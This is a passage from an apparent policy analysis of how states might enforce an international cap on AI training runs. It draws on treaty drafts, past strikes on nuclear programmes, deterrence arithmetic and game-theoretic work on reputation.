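The drafts also treat an attack on monitoring less severely than secret training. Both ban interference with satellites and other national means of verification, but neither lists such interference among the violations that justify Protective Actions. A state that blinded its rival's satellites would break the agreement, yet the rival would still need credible evidence of forbidden AI work before using force. Adding interference to the list would close this gap, but an accidental outage could then become grounds for bombing.

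A violator's purpose is easier to prove under the treaty draft, which presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. The draft also makes it difficult for a state to escape by withdrawing. A departing state must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence.

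Both drafts call pre-emptive attacks self-defence, but Corn and Jensen's analysis makes that claim hard to defend. Consent is probably a better argument, since every member would have agreed in advance to the possibility of an attack. But non-members would never have agreed, a violator could say it had withdrawn its consent, and many lawyers doubt that states can waive the ban on aggression. The drafts also have members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a state that has broken the agreement's main promise is unlikely to keep this one.

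Protective Actions must stop when the threat ends, so they are close to restoring responses. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, destroying a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would cost the violator roughly $3 billion. A great power that hoped to dominate its rivals might consider that cheap, so most of the deterrent would have to come from the sanctions, the surrendered hardware and the end of the agreement.

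### What states have done before

States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and these are the nearest precedents for forcibly stopping a covert run.

| Case | Time from suspicion to action | Setback | Target's power to retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | About 5 years | Reactor destroyed, but secret enrichment followed | Low: already at war with Iran |
| North Korea, 1994 | No attack | A deal froze plutonium production for 8 years | High: artillery within range of Seoul |
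| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | About 6 months after firm evidence | Reactor never rebuilt | Moderate: missiles that could reach Israel |
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | About 7 years | Between a few months and two years | Moderate: cyberattacks and allied militias |
| Iran, June 2025 | About 23 years | Early American estimates ran from months to two years | Moderate: missiles and drones |

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor with a single air raid, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the Iraqi programme, concluded that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. A violator that lost one covert site might likewise disperse its remaining chips and try again.

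Syria is the closest match in timing. It had been building a reactor at al-Kibar for about six years when Israel obtained photographs of its interior in 2007. Israel bombed the reactor that September and said nothing publicly until 2018. This silence let President Bashar al-Assad deny that he had lost a reactor, which reduced the pressure on him to retaliate. A quiet attack on a covert AI site might succeed in the same way. But it would do little to warn other states, and it would conflict with the public statement that the MIRI drafts require.

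Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, did not start a war. Iran answered with cyberattacks on American banks, according to American prosecutors. The case shows that states will carry out limited sabotage, though Stuxnet took years to prepare.

Iran answered the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 by firing hundreds of missiles at Israel and attacking an American base in Qatar after giving warning. Both sides then accepted a ceasefire, so even this much larger use of force stayed limited until the second war began eight months later.

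In that war, Iran extended its retaliation to the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, where its bombardment damaged Amazon's data centres. Just Security, an American law journal, concluded that the bombardment had started an armed conflict with both countries. A responder would have to consider that a violator might also attack the responder's companies' data centres in third countries, whose governments never agreed to bear that risk.

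A determined responder would probably move faster than these delays suggest. Israel and the United States often waited because they thought they had time, and diplomacy sometimes slowed the nuclear programmes. But they also had years to map the sites and rehearse their attacks, and a responder might not have that long if it discovered a data centre in the fifth month of a six-month training run.

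### Would a great power be different?

None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, and none could have done nearly as much damage to its attacker as it suffered. North Korea could have killed huge numbers of people in and around Seoul with ordinary artillery. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, but American planners expected that a war might cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, so the administration settled for a deal. When North Korea broke out of its restrictions in 2002, nobody attacked it.

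China is a closer comparison. In 1963 American officials asked whether the Soviet Union would help stop China from getting the bomb, and the following year the Johnson administration decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first weapon in October 1964. During border fighting in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow bombed China's nuclear facilities, but the Soviet Union never did.

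This history counts against Barnett's expectation that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would also enforce the limit by force. American leaders were worried about North Korea and China, but they were more worried about war. The comparison isn't exact, because they thought they could deter a nuclear-armed China. A leader who expected a covert run to end the country's independence, or to kill everyone, would have much more reason to attack, so G in the worked game would be far higher. But the leader would need to believe in that danger from an untested model, with advisers who probably disagreed.

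States do impose milder penalties on nuclear powers. After Poland's government declared martial law in 1981, the United States immediately suspended the landing rights of the Soviet airline Aeroflot, without following the procedure in the US-Soviet aviation treaty. The International Law Commission lists this among the cases in which states reacted to wrongs that had not injured them directly. The penalty was credible because Washington had already imposed it, but martial law lasted until 1983. A response that leaders will readily order against a great power may fall well below the 6.7 that deterrence requires in the game.

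### Making a limited response believable

One remedy is to agree on a ladder of responses beforehand, as in the MIRI drafts. Leaders could then take a small step without first deciding whether they would take the largest. Delaney argues that escalating gradually can show a rival which acts a state will not tolerate, even if nobody has defined them in advance. Penalties may be more persuasive than warnings. China, for example, has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. Delaney suggests that a government under pressure could save face by stopping its project and saying it did so because of its own safety concerns.

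But each step takes time. Suppose inspectors find a run with 60 days left. Allowing five days for an explanation, a week to organise and carry out an inspection and a month for sanctions would leave 18 days for everything else. The drafts let states skip steps in an emergency, but leaders who dread the next step can always decide that the situation is not yet an emergency. A published ladder also helps the violator to estimate the worst it will face. If it thinks leaders will never go beyond penalties worth 5, it may accept those penalties to get a model.

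A government could instead delegate the decision to commanders. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. Similar orders might let an enforcement command act after a strike on the responder's leaders or networks. An officer, unlike the automatic systems suggested for MACD, could notice that a warning made no sense.

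Delegation makes a threat credible only if the officers are more willing to act than the government. With *s* at 0.3, a penalty of 20 would deter the violator, but the responder would lose 7 by carrying it out, to avert a loss of 3. Leaders would have good reason to countermand the order if they could still reach the officers, and a violator might leave one telephone line working so that they could. Governments could more safely delegate reversible steps, such as freezing assets or suspending a small share of the violator's chips. Article 52 gives this some legal support by allowing urgent countermeasures without notice. However, these penalties may be too small to deter by themselves.

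A coalition could impose larger penalties by sharing the losses. Suppose three states would each avert a loss of 3 by acting together at *s* = 0.3. Imposing a penalty of 20, just above the 19.6 needed to deter, would lose them 7 in total. That is about 2.3 each, so every member gains by taking part. But if one member drops out, the other two would each lose 3.5 to avert a loss of 3, so they would do better to drop out as well. The violator would therefore need to bribe or frighten only one member to prevent the penalty.

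The law is a smaller obstacle to a coalition of treaty members. Each party to a disarmament treaty generally counts as injured by a serious breach, because each gave up its own weapons on condition that the others did too. The rights of non-members are less certain. The International Law Commission found that states had sometimes taken joint measures on behalf of others, but too rarely and inconsistently to establish a clear right. These cases show that coalitions can act quickly. The United States froze Iraqi assets on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the European Community also imposed sanctions. But nobody doubted that the invasion had happened, an advantage a coalition would lack if the training run were disputed.

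Reputation could also make a response worthwhile even if it hurts the state that carries it out, but Selten showed in 1978 that this argument is harder to justify than it looks. In his example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and a local rival in each town decides, one town after another, whether to open a competing shop. In each town, the store earns 5 if the rival stays out, 2 if they share the market and 0 if the store starts a price war. The rival earns 1 by staying out, 2 by sharing and 0 in a price war.

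In the last town the store has no reputation left to protect, so it will share the market. The rival in town 19 can work this out, so fighting there deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 rivals therefore open shops, and the store earns 40. Common sense suggests that the store should instead fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. If fighting three had scared off the other 17, it would have earned 85. Selten called this a paradox because he found the logic valid but still thought he would fight in the early towns.

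In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a small doubt about the store's motives can solve this problem. If rivals think the store might enjoy price wars, even a store that hates them gains by fighting early to preserve that doubt. The effect fades as the store nears the last town.

If a cap has a known expiry date, the responder will eventually face a last violation, after which it no longer needs a reputation for responding. Under an open-ended agreement, it can always expect to need that reputation later. But a covert run that seemed likely to give the violator a decisive lead could remove this incentive at any moment, because success would leave the responder with no later violations to deter. It would then respond only if the response was worthwhile in itself.

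Political scientists also disagree about how much reputation matters in a crisis. Daryl Press, who studied crises of the 1930s and the Cold War, found that leaders judged threats mainly by an enemy's current power and interests, not by whether it had kept its word before. If he is right, punishing a late chip declaration this year would do little to persuade a violator that the responder would bomb a data centre five years later. The punishment might still show whether the inspectors, lawyers and allies could agree on a penalty within days.
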